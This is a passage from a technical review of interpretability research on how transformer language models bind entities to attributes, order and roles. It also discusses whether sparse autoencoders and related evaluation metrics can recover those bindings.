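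For a fixed $\alpha$, the second bracket is the same whichever token came first, so the order can't be read from the position vectors alone, and the head has to use unequal weights. With two heads, the model could send each token through a different matrix, which would be additive matrix binding.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes an earlier example in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. In these "onion" representations, the magnitude of a token's vector, rather than its direction, indicates its position. The onion code uses absolute magnitudes, whereas the transformer's code depends on their ratio, so $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(1.4, 0.6)$ stand for the same order in the transformer. Many transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, which would erase an overall scale but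 preserve a ratio.

The recurrent networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only the onion solution, while those with at least 128 units stored the token at each position in a separate subspace. The transformer in *Order by Scale* was also a constrained toy, and the researchers plan to remove the constraints and look for the mechanism in language models. It is unclear whether a larger model with more heads would still store order this way.

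### One latent that reverses the order

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this transformer. In one SAE, a single latent's value correlated at 0.807 with the attention difference (how much more the model attends to the first input than to the second). For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004.

The other latents could still carry information about order despite their low correlations. For example, a perfect graded latent for the token 4 would have the value $\alpha$ when 4 comes first, $1-\alpha$ when 4 comes second and 0 otherwise. If 4 is equally common in both places and the weights don't depend on the tokens, the two cases cancel and the latent's correlation with the attention difference is zero. Yet comparing this latent with the one for 9 would recover the order perfectly. The dictionary could therefore contain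 the graded token latents that theory predicts without this measure detecting them.

Scaling the latent that tracks attention made the model swap 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of the outputs where the latent was active. Scaling an inactive latent does nothing because its value is zero. If all the swaps came from active cases, the latent was active for about 64% of outputs ($0.498/0.778$). A latent for one token would be active much less often unless the vocabulary were tiny, so this one probably represents something that many token pairs share.

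The position vectors in the equation above might explain how one latent can affect so many pairs, though this is only a conjecture. If $\alpha$ varies between prompts, the head's output moves along the direction $W(p_1 - p_2)$ in proportion to $\alpha$, whichever tokens are present. A latent along that direction could signal to later parts of the model whether the stronger token came first or second. Changing that latent could then reverse the output for many different pairs without changing the token latents.

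The 77.8% figure is more informative than the 49.8% figure. If an edit only erased the order, the model would have to guess between two arrangements and would swap the order in about half of the outputs the edit affected. Editing the latent when it was active swapped considerably more than half. These swaps were also selective in the sense of the editing criterion, because they changed the order and kept both tokens.

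About half of the outputs did not swap. In roughly 36% of all outputs, the latent was off, so scaling it could not swap the tokens. The model still has to represent order in those cases, perhaps through other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In another 14% or so, the latent was on but scaling it did not swap the tokens. The change may have been too small, or other latents may have preserved the original order. If the task allows repeated tokens, some outputs can't change, since 4 followed by 4 is the same in both orders. Separating these explanations would require editing several latents at once and checking whether swaps become more common as the scaling factor grows.

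### What on/off readings miss

A researcher who recorded only whether the latent fired would have seen it fire for most outputs and might have dismissed it as too general to interpret. They could not have predicted that changing the latent's value would reverse the order.

The correlation of 0.807 alone does not show that the latent is graded. If the attention difference were spread evenly over some range, a latent that turned on for the top 64% of that range, always with the same activation, would have a correlation of 0.83 with the difference. The steering result is better evidence, because multiplying an active latent by a positive number leaves it on, so if the output changes, the model must be sensitive to the latent's value. A direct test would compute the correlation only over cases where the latent is active.

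The token latents would lose even more. In a set of prompts that all contain both 4 and 9, half in each order, both token latents fire on every prompt. Each therefore has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67 at detecting "4 then 9", the same as a detector that always outputs yes. The "4" latent gets a perfect 1.00 on the ranking-based quality score, because its activation is always higher when 4 comes first.

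On/off readings are common. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 synthetic features, counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero, then calculates precision, recall and F1. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) converts SAE activations over 10 million tokens to true or false before matching features between two kinds of language model. An on/off reading is reasonable for finding where a concept appears, but it would treat "4, 9" and "9, 4" as identical.

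In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) removed graded values altogether by training SAEs whose activations can only be 0 or 1. They did this because many ordinary latents make sense only when strongly active, and they argue that continuous values allow uninterpretable information to be "smuggled in". Their binary latents were more interpretable, but reconstruction got worse and more latents fired extremely often. When interpretability scores were adjusted for how often latents fire, ordinary SAEs did slightly better.

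The order code stores meaningful information in graded magnitudes, which a binary dictionary could represent only with extra latents. With one binary latent per token, both orders would have the same reconstruction. Keeping the order would take two latents per token, for example one that adds $0.7\,v_4$ and another that adds $0.3\,v_4$. The latents would then be easier to read, but each token would appear twice in the dictionary although the model has only one direction for it. If the weights varied between prompts, even two latents per token would be too few.

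### Finding the links in a maze

An opening between two maze cells is the same in both directions, whereas order matters in a pair of tokens to be copied. The opening is still a binding, because the cells alone don't determine the maze. For example, in a two-by-two block, two horizontal openings and two vertical openings involve the same four cells but form different mazes.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* that a linear decoder can reconstruct an entire maze from the residual stream at a single token. A follow-up trained SAEs on two maze-solving transformers, Stan and Terry. The prompt lists each link between cells as four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, another cell and a semicolon. Heads in the first layer copy information about the two cells to the semicolon, so its vector holds one link, just as each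 comma's vector in the entity-binding transformer holds one fact.

In Stan, the heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard. One head attends to cells of one color and two others to cells of the other color. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colors, so every link has one of each. Ignoring other contents of the stream, the vector at the semicolon is roughly

$$x \approx c + W_{\text{even}}\, t_{\text{even}} + W_{\text{odd}}\, t_{\text{odd}}$$

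where $c$ is the semicolon's own vector, the $t$ are the cell vectors and $W_{\text{odd}}$ combines the two heads for that color. This is additive matrix binding with color as the role. It also suits a link that has no direction, because listing the cells in the opposite order doesn't change which matrix applies to which cell.

To find latents for links, the researchers trained decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests, each checking whether one variable exceeds a threshold. Each tree predicted whether a particular link was present from the SAE's activations at the semicolon. The researchers used 10,000 examples per link, half with the link and half without. Unlike a linear probe over the whole dictionary, a small tree shows which few latents identify the link, and its thresholds don't have to be zero.

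In Terry, a single latent identified each link almost perfectly, while in Stan the trees used two latents, one specific to the link and one that appeared for all links. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same two-part code, so the result does not depend on a single training run. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to how they encode position. Stan learns a vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position. But the models also differ in number of attention heads, and two models are too few to isolate the cause.

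The link latents in Stan are conjunctive, although the heads write each link as a sum over cells. The researchers found that the latents' directions were consistent with these sums after they subtracted 0.6 times the direction of the general latent, a coefficient they chose to give the best match. An SAE can therefore turn an additive code into clean pair latents, as theory suggested it might.

### Adding a link and removing one

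The researchers also tested whether the link latents control the model's path. They changed a latent's activation, decoded the result and put it back into the residual stream. They counted an edit as successful if the model then behaved as if the maze had changed in that way. In one example, they added a link between cells (1,2) and (1,3) to Terry's maze by turning on latent 250.

Adding links worked better than removing them. This was somewhat surprising, because a missing link has no semicolon in the prompt, so the researchers had to activate its latent at semicolons that belonged to other links. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and all removals failed. The failed removals are weak evidence about Stan's latents, because testing a removal required a maze with one more link than Stan had seen in training, and Stan could not solve such mazes anyway. The evidence that removal is harder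 therefore comes mainly from Terry.

The researchers suggest that the models rely more on signs that a link is present than on signs that it is absent. Alternatively, the removal may have been incomplete. Turning off the link latent at the semicolon leaves the two cell tokens in the prompt, and later layers could recover the link from them. When a link is added, the prompt has no corresponding tokens to contradict it.

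Stan fails when a prompt lists more links than its training prompts did, because the extra links require unfamiliar position vectors. Adding a link through an SAE latent requires no new position, and Stan can sometimes use a link added this way, which a test on ordinary prompts would not have shown. The link latents are therefore at least partly separate from the positions at which the links appear. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models can reason with more active features than were present in training.

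The main edits used activations calculated from a modified maze. Setting the latent to a fixed value of 10 instead was mostly less effective, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to magnitude. But for one illustrated link, the latent's highest natural activation was about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan. A value of 10 may have pushed some of Terry's latents far outside their normal range, so the failures don't necessarily mean that moderate differences in strength carry information.

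### Why links fit in a dictionary

The links may have clean latents partly because there are so few of them. The cells in the study's examples have coordinates from 0 to 5, which gives 36 cells and 60 possible links. Stan's SAE has more than 1,400 latents, and each link appears often in training. In the entity-binding transformer, *Investigating Relational Composition* used 1,024 latents for 1,000 addresses and found few clean latents. The two experiments also differ in their models and SAE training, so the number of possible pairs is a plausible but unproven explanation for the different results.

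Larger mazes would not change this much, because a cell can link only to its neighbours. A square grid with $n$ cells on each side has $n^2$ cells and $2n(n-1)$ possible links, which is always fewer than two links per cell. A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 cells and 19,800 possible links, compared with almost 50 million if any two cells could be linked.

People and cities are more like the second case. Any person can live in any city, so a dictionary can't have a latent for every pair. A magnitude code needs no new direction for a new pair, but if one vector held many tokens, the model would have to distinguish many strengths, and the copying task tested only two.

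## How pretrained language models bind entities to attributes

In the toy transformers, researchers could work out the binding code almost entirely from the architecture. Pretrained language models could use many more codes, and nobody knows in advance which ones they do use. Researchers therefore change the activations at a few tokens and check whether the model now assigns Bob's city to Alice. These studies did not train SAEs, but their results narrow down which latents an SAE would need.

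### Binding IDs

Most of this work builds on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, which studied prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. Most of its experiments used LLaMA-30B. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a marker to each person and each country:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

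Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the entity and the attribute, and $k$ is the number of the pair. The markers $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

They first replaced the activations at one country's token, in every layer, with those from the same position in another prompt. When the other prompt had Italy there, the model placed Alice in Italy's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. They then shifted the positions that attention assigns to the two people's tokens until the two had swapped. The answers hardly changed, so the link between person and country does not depend on where the tokens are.

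The most direct test changed only the markers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second markers by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap the two markers. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairing.

| Markers exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
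|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the second edit restored the original answers. If the edits had only damaged the activations, two would have done more harm than one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

These results are encouraging for SAEs, because an average over many prompts would not work if the markers were random in each prompt, which in theory is the worst case for an SAE. The markers also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, accuracy on the capitals task was 0.88 with its own markers, 0.80 with markers from a task about fruits, 0.71 with markers from a task about colored shapes, and 0.30 with no markers. The same directions could therefore recur many times when an SAE is trained on varied text. The SAE might still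 fail to learn them if they account for little of the variance, which the experiments did not measure.

Another difficulty is that the markers lie in a continuous space rather than forming a fixed set of directions, and an SAE could divide that space in many ways. In LLaMA-13B, many linear combinations of markers also worked as markers, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the two markers were close together.

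A successful SAE would have one latent that fires on the first pair, whichever country it contains, and another that does the same for the second pair. Swapping these latents' values between the two countries' tokens should reverse the answers, as in the second row of the table. Feng and Steinhardt did not run this test. A simple first check would be to count how many latents an SAE needs to reproduce their difference vectors. Success on this task might not extend to others, because Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

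### Reading a fact from two tokens

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the markers to build propositional probes, which read facts from a model's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one probe that finds names, another that finds countries, and a binding probe that checks whether a name and a country have matching values in a "binding subspace" of the activations. If they match, the method outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

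This is more flexible than training one probe per proposition because, in principle, it can output a pair that never occurred in the probes' training data, if the name and country probes detect both parts.

It also shows how joint reading could work when a binding spans two tokens. SAE latents for names and countries would replace the first two probes, and marker latents would replace the binding subspace. The SAE processes each token separately, so comparing tokens would still require an external rule. The method would succeed if a few latents per token were enough to recover who lives where in new prompts.

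The published descriptions of propositional probes do not include such a test. An easy diagnostic would be to run the original binding probe on the SAE's reconstructions. If the probe works there but no small group of latents reveals the binding, the SAE has kept the markers in an unreadable form. If the probe fails, the reconstruction has lost them.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* repeats the usual objection that a model may not use the information a probe decodes, and this objection applies here too. The marker exchange in LLaMA partly answers it for binding IDs, but a new SAE latent would need its own intervention to test whether the model uses it.

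### Order as a marker

The marker might have a simple meaning, such as "first" or "second", as *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) proposed. The paper applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the activations of entities. According to the summary in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a low-dimensional subspace contained the order of the entities and attributes, and changing an entity's activation along it made the model pair that entity with a different attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui call this order information an ordering ID. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", giving the cup the bowl's ordering ID should make the model pair the cup with green.

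This is compatible with the finding that moving tokens hardly changes the answers, because a vector can contain the information "first pair" wherever the experimenter moves it. Feng and Steinhardt number their markers by pair, so ordering IDs can be seen as a more specific account of binding IDs.

Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit that language models use to track entities and found that fine-tuning strengthens an existing positional mechanism. Their later work describes a "lookback" in Llama-3-70B. For example, if Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, a question about Bob and the jar leads the model to use their ordering IDs as a pointer to retrieve the matching content. The toy transformer with additive addresses also used addresses to retrieve payloads, but its addresses contained the entity and relation themselves, not their order.

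Order latents would be easy to overlook. If a latent fired for the second person in every prompt, a researcher might assume it only tracks position in the text, although it could be half of the binding. The researcher could distinguish the two by inserting filler text before the pair, which changes its position but not its order, and then swapping the latent's value with that of another pair.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the first option of a multiple-choice question has an atypical representation, and noted a similar effect in the ordering-ID subspace. A latent for the first pair may therefore mark the start of a list rather than a position in an order.

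### Three signals in longer lists

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) revised this account by using longer lists, with up to 20 groups. The clearest evidence for positional retrieval had come from prompts with two or three groups. Studies with seven groups had also found positional retrieval, but it predicted the models' behaviour less accurately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks.

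They designed pairs of prompts in which different retrieval mechanisms predict different answers. For example:

- The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the last token's activation from the source prompt into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

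| Signal in the copied activation | Content in this example | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| positional | second group | jam |
| lexical | Ann | ale |
| reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| none | | tea |

The positional signal alone controlled the answer for the first and last groups, but it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of a list of 20. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, as if the signal were blurred, and others followed the lexical or reflexive signals.

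To test this account, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores that Gemma-2-2B gives to the groups:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional signal is a bell curve around group $i_P$, with a width that depends on the position. The other two signals each favor a single group, $i_L$ or $i_R$. The predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual distribution, where 1 means identical. A purely positional account that put all its probability on one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

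Position may still be useful despite the 0.44 score, because the measure heavily penalizes a prediction that puts all its probability on one group. Such a prediction would score 0.44 against a distribution with about 24% of its probability on that group. Replacing the bell curve with a single position in the full formula lowered the similarity only to 0.85. The prompts were also designed to make the signals conflict. The signals agree in ordinary prompts, so the 20% figure is not the share of ordinary answers that depend on position.

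The disagreement with earlier studies comes mostly from differences in the tasks. When there are only two groups, each is either first or last, where positional retrieval is strongest. Feng and Steinhardt could replace a country's activations with ones from a prompt about a different person without breaking the link to Alice. A purely lexical search for Alice's name should have failed, so their result is good evidence for order-like markers in short lists, but not in lists of 20.

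An SAE at the last token would need latents for all three signals. The order latents might overlap for neighbouring groups, while the latents for names and pointers should be specific. Copying only the order latents should change the answer to "jam", and copying only the "Ann" latent should change it to "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole vector and separated the signals through prompt design, so they did not show that each signal has its own directions. An SAE experiment could test this.

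### What a token can contain

A model needs the reflexive signal because it can't find out who loves tea just by searching for "tea". In the language models studied here, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not reached "tea", so the vector at "Tim" can't contain the fact that he loves tea. The vector at "tea" can contain information about both Tim and tea because "Tim" comes earlier.

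For "What does Tim love?", the model can therefore search for a token that contains Tim's name and read "tea" there. This is lexical retrieval. For "Who loves tea?", no vector at "Tim" contains "tea", so the model needs several steps:

1. Tim's token creates a pointer to itself.
2. The token "tea" copies that pointer.
3. The word "tea" in the question retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea".
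4. The last token receives the pointer and follows it to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the last token receives a pointer to the answer and not the answer itself. They used a source prompt whose answer was "cod", a word absent from the original prompt, and copied the last token's activation from the source prompt into the original. Copying the activation just before retrieval did not make Gemma answer "cod", because the word the pointer referred to was not in the original prompt. Copying it one layer later did, so Gemma could output an absent word once that word had been retrieved.

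They also blocked attention between particular tokens. When the model needed the reflexive signal, blocking the question's entity from attending to its earlier occurrence and the next token reduced accuracy to 6%. When the lexical signal was enough, the model stayed 90% accurate even with the question's entity blocked from attending to any earlier entity.

The token at which researchers read an SAE therefore determines which bindings it could possibly find. For "Alice lives in Paris." followed by a question about Alice:

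| Token | What its vector can contain |
|---|---|
| "Alice" in the statement | Alice and an address, but not the new fact about Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris, the address, and Alice's name |
| full stop | the complete fact |
| "Alice" in the question | Alice and anything retrieved from the statement |

An SAE has not failed if it has no latent for Alice-with-Paris at the first "Alice". Stored facts are different, because a model may already associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris when it reads the tower's name. A later mention of an entity can also contain its attributes, which is why the last row of the table matters. Steele and colleagues used items in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, followed by the words "Consider the cup". Linear probes could decode both colors at that final "cup".

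Measures that expect a latent to fire on tokens before the fact is complete will underestimate an SAE. Suppose a researcher labels all five tokens of "Alice lives in Paris." as examples of Alice-with-Paris. A latent that fires only at "Paris" and the full stop has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57. It can't do better, because the first three tokens come before the fact is complete.

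Information also moves after the model has read the whole fact. Wong and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on four-option questions, shuffling the letters but keeping the options in order so that position didn't determine the letter. At the line break after the last option, probes could read which option was correct, but not which letter the model should output. The letter became readable near the point where the model had to answer. An SAE at the line break could therefore have a latent for "third option is correct" but none that binds that option to the letter C.

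In Gemma-2-2B, the positional and lexical signals at entity tokens affected retrieval in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive signal did so in layers 6 to 12. A negative result from an SAE at one layer is therefore weak evidence about other layers. Edits may also need to cover more than one token, because Feng and Steinhardt found that both an entity's token and the next one contained its binding information.

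### A grid of entities and relations

An order number for the pair is not enough when each entity has several attributes. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the model has to distinguish the two cities. Dai and colleagues (2026) tested Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on passages like this, with several people or objects and several relations for each. They describe a code with two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, which follow the order in which entities and relations first appear. Berlin might be coded as (2, 2) if Jose is the second entity and "lives in" is the second relation.

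A linear method trained to predict both numbers from the activation at each attribute token needed only a few dimensions for an almost perfect fit at layer 15. The activations formed a rough grid in the two most useful dimensions. When attributes' activations were moved across this grid, each attribute was the model's preferred answer near its own cell, and its score fell smoothly as its activation moved away. Disturbances in the grid's subspace reduced accuracy sharply, while similar disturbances in a random subspace had little or no effect.

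Dai and colleagues used an unusual form of question, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", in which the model has to infer the relation from the example. They chose it because a direct question could let the model copy an answer by matching words. This form isolates the grid better, but it shows less about how often models use the grid for ordinary questions. Word matching resembles lexical retrieval, so the grid and the three retrieval signals may coexist in one model. The tasks differ too much to show that either account is wrong.

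If the grid is regular, the activation at an attribute token is approximately

$$x \approx f(a) + i\,d_E + j\,d_R$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the entity and relation numbers and $d_E$ and $d_R$ are fixed directions. This is an additive address like the one in the toy transformer, but the entities and relations lie along two scales instead of having separate directions.

For five entities and four relations, an SAE could use two graded latents, nine latents (one for each entity number and each relation number) or 20 latents (one for each entity-relation pair). The two graded latents would match the model's code most closely, but they would score badly on measures that consider only whether a latent fires. For example, a latent that fires for all five entities, at a different strength for each, has an F1 of only 0.33 at detecting the third entity.

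Separate latents for the middle cells may be difficult to learn. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If the entity numbers lie exactly on a line, any such latent that fires for the third entity must also fire for every entity before it or every entity after it. A TopK SAE could avoid this because it keeps only the k largest activations, so whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents.

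A linear probe could fit well even if the numbers don't lie on a line. If each entity number had its own perpendicular direction, the probe could still output 1, 2 or 3 by giving each direction the right weight. An SAE could help distinguish these cases, since separate directions would favor clean latents for each number, but Dai and colleagues did not train one. The best test would be to move Berlin from one cell to another by changing only the order latents, then check that the model's answers change while Berlin's own latent does not.

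Some passages also need an index for the context in which an attribute holds. In the example of the cup and the painting, Steele and colleagues found that a subspace of at most four dimensions controls whether the model outputs the real color or the painted one. A subspace trained on one type of context, such as fiction, also partly controlled others, such as beliefs and past events. They observed this in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B. An SAE could therefore recover the entity and the relation but still give a false description of the text if it had no latent for "in the painting".

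### How many bindings a model can hold

An SAE can't recover a binding that the model failed to form. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs models can recall from a list, with distracting text before the question. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew with model size:

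$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ a constant. Doubling the size would raise capacity by about 77%. The fit explains 73% of the variance, but it covers only four model families.

Model size predicted recall less well in a broader set of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The list length at which recall fell below the halfway point ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, with a median of 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6, although the largest had 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. These are behavioural measurements, so they don't show whether a model lost the binding or only failed to retrieve it.

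An SAE trained on a small model could lack binding latents simply because the model doesn't bind entities to attributes. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models are popular for SAE experiments because they take little compute to study. In one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's two measurements, the GPT-2 models they tested could not reliably recall even one entity-attribute pair, though in the other the models' limit was three pairs. Pythia-160M answered correctly only 59% of the time when given one pair.

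A sound experiment would therefore report both the model's accuracy and the SAE's at every list length. The most interesting result would be a length at which the model answers wrongly but the correct pairing can still be read from a few latents. That would show that the model's problem is in retrieval. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not examine SAEs.

### When binding IDs emerge

GPT-2's architecture does not explain its weak results. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and each sequence used a new pairing.

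Activations at the final token have one average for questions about the first pair and another for questions about the second. Replacing one average with the other made the model give the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases, even for entities left out of the averages. The rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and to 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute in training. Varied data therefore seems to encourage a general marker instead of associations with particular tokens.

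Surprisingly, a network with no attention also reached 100%, which shows a limit of the test. Li and Webb changed the activation at the question, where the pair's position (e.g. "first pair") is enough to determine the answer. They did not exchange separate markers on the entities and attributes as Feng and Steinhardt did, and their network without attention has no separate activation for each token. Their result shows that both networks compute which pair the question is about, though possibly in different ways.

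Li and Webb did not train SAEs on these small models, but the models would be useful for testing SAEs because researchers can control how strongly the marker emerges. An SAE should find a "first pair" latent in the models trained on varied data and a weaker one, or none, in the model with five tokens. If the latents were equally clean in both, they would be poor evidence that a model uses a general marker.

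### A sparse dictionary that misses roles

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the directions in a different kind of sparse dictionary show who did what to whom, for example whether a doctor treated someone or received the treatment. The dictionary has one direction for each token (a word or word piece) in the model's vocabulary, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that token. As in an SAE, a small number of active directions represents each activation.

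In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, linear probes on the full residual stream identified the role almost perfectly. Probes on the dictionary's part of the activation performed close to chance, and worse than probes on a random subspace of the same dimension. The comparison with a random subspace matters because a small subspace contains less information than the full stream.

The result shows that a dictionary can represent every participant correctly and still omit their roles. It does not show that an SAE would omit them too. This dictionary's directions stand for output tokens, and there is no obvious token for "the one who did it", whereas an SAE can learn directions that match no word. The dictionary also explains only 6 to 7% of the variance in activations, while SAEs usually explain most of it. Removing the ten most active directions damaged binding specifically in only one of the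 three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT, so most of the role information in the other two apparently lies elsewhere.

The same design would work for an SAE with few changes. Dawlah and colleagues tested their probes on words absent from the probes' training data, and varied the order of the participants independently of their roles. If a few SAE latents identified the role under those conditions, and did better than an equal number of random directions, that would be good evidence that the SAE had captured more than which participants were present.

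## Relational latents found in pretrained models

Four studies test whether SAEs trained on pretrained models recover not only words but also roles and relations. They often find usable latents for a word, a name or a country, but less reliably for its position or its relation to something else. None of the four gives two people different cities in one prompt and then swaps the latents that link each person to a city, which would be the SAE equivalent of Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of binding IDs.

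### Subjects and objects in six models

Zhang and McCoy trained SAEs on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student." They used all 29,645 sentences that this template gives with five verbs and 77 occupations, each of which can be subject or object, and kept a tenth for testing. Three of the models they studied are language models, from which they took the last layer's activation at the full stop. The other three are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

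Each target concept is a word in a syntactic slot, such as "subject-actor" or "verb-see". There are 159 of these, 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs. The researchers compared three kinds of SAE:

- A top-k SAE learns its latents without labels.
- A supervised SAE has 159 latents, one assigned to each concept, and an extra loss term that rewards high scores for the three concepts in the sentence.
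- A constructed SAE needs no SAE training, because the researchers calculated its weights from a tensor product fitted to the model's activations.

Every SAE explained more than 91% of the variance. The table gives the average quality score. A latent's quality score is the probability that it is more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it.

| Model | Kind of model | Top-k | Supervised | Constructed |
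|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | language | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The top-k scores are higher for language models, but this may be because of how the researchers chose the SAEs. They searched over many settings for the language models and kept the SAE with the highest quality on validation sentences, whereas for the embedding models they looked for a good balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

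The SAEs they kept for the language models also have a $k$ of 64 or 128, although each sentence has only three concepts. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has the best top-k score, about an eighth of the dictionary is active on each sentence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that having too many active latents led SAEs to mix features in toy data, so these SAEs may rank sentences well without having one clean latent per concept.

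### An encoder built from a tensor product

The constructed SAE shows how a latent for a word in a role can follow from the tensor product code. Zhang and McCoy start from the fitted activation $h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b$, where $E = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$ adds up the products of fillers and roles. To detect a particular filler $f_\star$ in role $j$, they take three steps:

1. Subtract $b$ and multiply by an approximate inverse $W^+$, which recovers $E$.
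2. Multiply $E$ by the unbinding vector $u_j$, which recovers $f_j$, the filler that actually occupies role $j$.
3. Take the inner product of $f_j$ with $f_\star$.

All three steps are linear, so they combine into one row of encoder weights $d$ and one bias $c$:

$$d = (W^+)^\top (u_j \otimes f_\star), \qquad c = -d^\top b$$

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(d^\top h + c), \qquad d^\top h + c \approx f_\star^\top E\,u_j = \langle f_\star, f_j \rangle$$

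The "subject-actor" latent compares the vector for "actor" with the vector for whatever fills the subject slot. Repeating this for every word and slot gives the full encoder, and the decoder is the encoder's pseudoinverse.

This derivation does not make the latents sparse. If the vectors for "actor" and "artist" have a positive inner product, the "subject-actor" latent also fires, more weakly, when the subject is an artist. The quality score does not penalize this as long as the latent fires more strongly for actors. The derivation explains how an encoder could detect a word in a role, but not why training would favor such latents over conjunctive ones.

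For Qwen3-8B, the tensor product explains 71% of the variance, while the SAE constructed from it explains 99%. The tensor product uses only the labels of the three concepts. The SAE takes the activation itself as input, and its latents can take any positive value, so it can reconstruct variation that the labels do not describe. Its 99% is therefore not evidence that a subject, a verb and an object make up nearly all of the activation.

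### What the quality score leaves open

A latent that fires whenever "actor" appears, as subject or object, contains no information about the word's role. On Zhang and McCoy's sentences, it would still score 99.4% on "subject-actor", because only one in 77 of the sentences with a different subject has "actor" as its object, so the latent would rank almost every negative example correctly. All the top-k scores in the table are below 99.4%, so they don't show that an unsupervised SAE ties words to roles.

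Best-F1 would reveal the problem, because the same latent has a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 on "subject-actor". Computing the quality score only on sentences where the word appears in exactly one of the two roles would also reveal it, because a latent that ignores roles would then score 50%.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. ModernBERT's SAE has 1,024 latents for 159 concepts. If one latent for each concept scored 100% and the other 865 scored 50%, the average would be 58%, even though the SAE captured every concept. The actual average of 72.5% could come from an SAE that captures every concept or from one that captures few of them well.

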